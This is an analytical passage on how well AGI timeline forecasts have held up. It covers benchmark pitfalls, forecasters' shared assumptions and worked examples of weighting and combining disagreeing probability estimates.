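The percentage combines errors in opposite directions. The scenario gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. It also predicted that China's government would bring the country's AI companies together by mid-2026, and there is no sign of that. Whether the overall pace comes out at 70% or 90% depends on which predictions count and how much weight each gets.

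A good record so far is also weak evidence for the part of the scenario that worries people most, the explosive progress after AI has automated AI research. The scenario's first eighteen months mainly continue existing trends, so a forecaster who expected those trends and then a plateau would have done just as well up to now.

### Definitions, benchmarks and shared assumptions

Large language models wrote most of RAND's 2026 review, while RAND researchers directed the models and checked and revised the text. The researchers report catching invented citations, but the review still repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts without the correction. The review's explanation of why forecasts go wrong is nonetheless useful, and other evidence supports much of it.

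Some of the uncertainty comes from definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes between when a capability first exists (perhaps only inside one company), when businesses widely use it, and when society visibly changes. A computer scientist who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

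The superforecasters' answers in and after the 2022 tournament show how much the definition of AGI matters. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that their median forecast was a roughly 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. A survey after the tournament used a stricter definition: cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or would transform the economy as profoundly. Their median for this was only 13%, even though the deadline was 2070.

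Benchmarks are another source of error. Training data sometimes includes the test questions, and companies have reasons to optimise for well-known tests. For example, a model Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Both problems make progress look faster than it is, while benchmarks that have become too easy hide further progress.

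RAND's review also warns that few people build these forecasting models and that outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Forecasters and AI companies share friends, incentives and assumptions, so they can all be wrong in the same way. Their forecasts can also affect the outcome. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon may attract investment that brings it sooner, or alarm a government into slowing research.

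The review rates trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, but rates predictions of a particular year low. It also rates the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust, partly because surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved that way. That rating is too high if the forecasters have been reading one another's work, because their forecasts would then not be independent.

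### What nobody can score yet

A forecast that a model will score 80% on a test by a certain date is easy to check, but building up a record of such forecasts takes years. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023.

Forecasts of dangerous capability are much harder to score. The closest example is probably Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 was 20 percentage points too low. The AI Security Institute similarly expected AI systems to take much longer to defeat its hardest simulated network than they did. Both errors suggest that people have underestimated progress in hacking, but these are only two cases, and neither involved defenders who fought back.

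There are still no standard tests for strategic awareness or for long campaigns against human opponents, so nobody can tell whether forecasts that AI would master them by 2026 were right. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have the same problem, except where a panel or a named judge will decide. In the tournament, Bostrom will judge whether AGI exists by 2030. Superforecasters put the chance that he will say yes at 1%, and experts in the field put it at 9%, but only five of those experts answered.

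The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions answered so far and their views about risks by 2100. Accurate and inaccurate participants held much the same range of views, so short-range accuracy is not yet a reason to trust one person's long-range forecasts over another's. More questions will have answers in 2030, which will allow a better test.

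Forecasters in 2022 expected AI progress to be slower than it was, but many have since corrected for this, so moving every current date earlier also risks correcting twice. Todd says that his forecasts improved once he fixed his two mistakes at the end of 2025, and shifting them again would make them too early.

### Combining views that disagree

Someone who can't decide between several views can give each a weight and average their probabilities. The numbers below are invented examples of the probability that some threshold, such as APS systems becoming feasible, will have been reached.

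| View | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research will soon speed itself up | 80% | 95% |
| Shortages of chips and money will slow progress | 20% | 50% |
| AI needs important new ideas | 15% | 55% |
| Average with equal weights | 38% | 67% |
| Average with 10% on self-acceleration and 45% on each other view | 24% | 57% |

For 2030, the last row comes from:

0.10 × 80% + 0.45 × 20% + 0.45 × 15% ≈ 24%

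A reader who thinks the self-acceleration view is probably wrong, and gives it only a tenth of the weight, still gets almost a one in four chance by 2030. Dropping that view would leave 17.5%, because an early date is also possible under the other two. She would have to reject all three sets of numbers to get below 5%.

The weights affect the 2030 average more than the 2050 average. Each extra 10 percentage points of weight on the self-acceleration view, taken equally from the other two, adds about 6 points to the 2030 average and about 4 to the 2050 average.

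Events should also change the weights. Suppose the reader starts with equal weights and 2030 passes without the threshold being reached. Self-acceleration had given that outcome only a 20% chance, while the other views had given it 80% and 85%. Its new weight is:

20 ÷ (20 + 80 + 85) ≈ 11%

Her probability that the threshold will be reached by 2050 then falls from 67% to about 46%. A few uneventful years would be strong evidence against the fastest timeline but would not settle the longer-term question.

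### Forecasts that share inputs

Averaging works best when forecasters make different mistakes, because some of the mistakes cancel out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three methods each have a typical error of six years. If their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is:

6 ÷ √3 ≈ 3.5 years

But if half of the variance in each method's error comes from a shared source, such as a benchmark that overstates progress, the typical error of the average is 4.9 years. Adding more methods of the same kind would help little, since even a hundred would leave an error of almost 4.3 years.

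Forecasts of AI share many inputs. Several models use METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's figures for computing power, and most of the AI Futures Project's November methods relied on METR's findings about Anthropic. Forecasters also borrow from one another. Teams in the 2022 tournament cited Cotra's revised dates, the Metaculus medians and AI Impacts' surveys in their written explanations, which Hadshar collected. When the tournament's forecasts agree with those sources, it is partly because the participants had read them.

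This applies to late dates as well as early ones. If a hundred researchers each say 2050 because sensible people seem to say it, their agreement is hardly better evidence than one researcher's guess. Agreement is stronger evidence when the forecasters reason from different information. For example, an engineer's estimate of when enough chips will exist and a psychologist's estimate of how far models are from human judgement could be wrong for different reasons.

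### Uncertainty in both directions

The poor record of past forecasts is a reason to widen a forecast in both directions, not just to move it later. Suppose a forecaster's median date for reaching the threshold is 2045, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of seven years. She then sees about a 2% chance of reaching it before 2030. If past forecasters' mistakes persuade her to widen the standard deviation to fifteen years, that chance rises to about 16%, and so does the chance of reaching it after 2060.

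A forecaster whose median is already very close can't move much probability to earlier dates, because there is hardly any time left before it. If she expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and decides that she has been overconfident, nearly all of the change goes to the 2030s and beyond.
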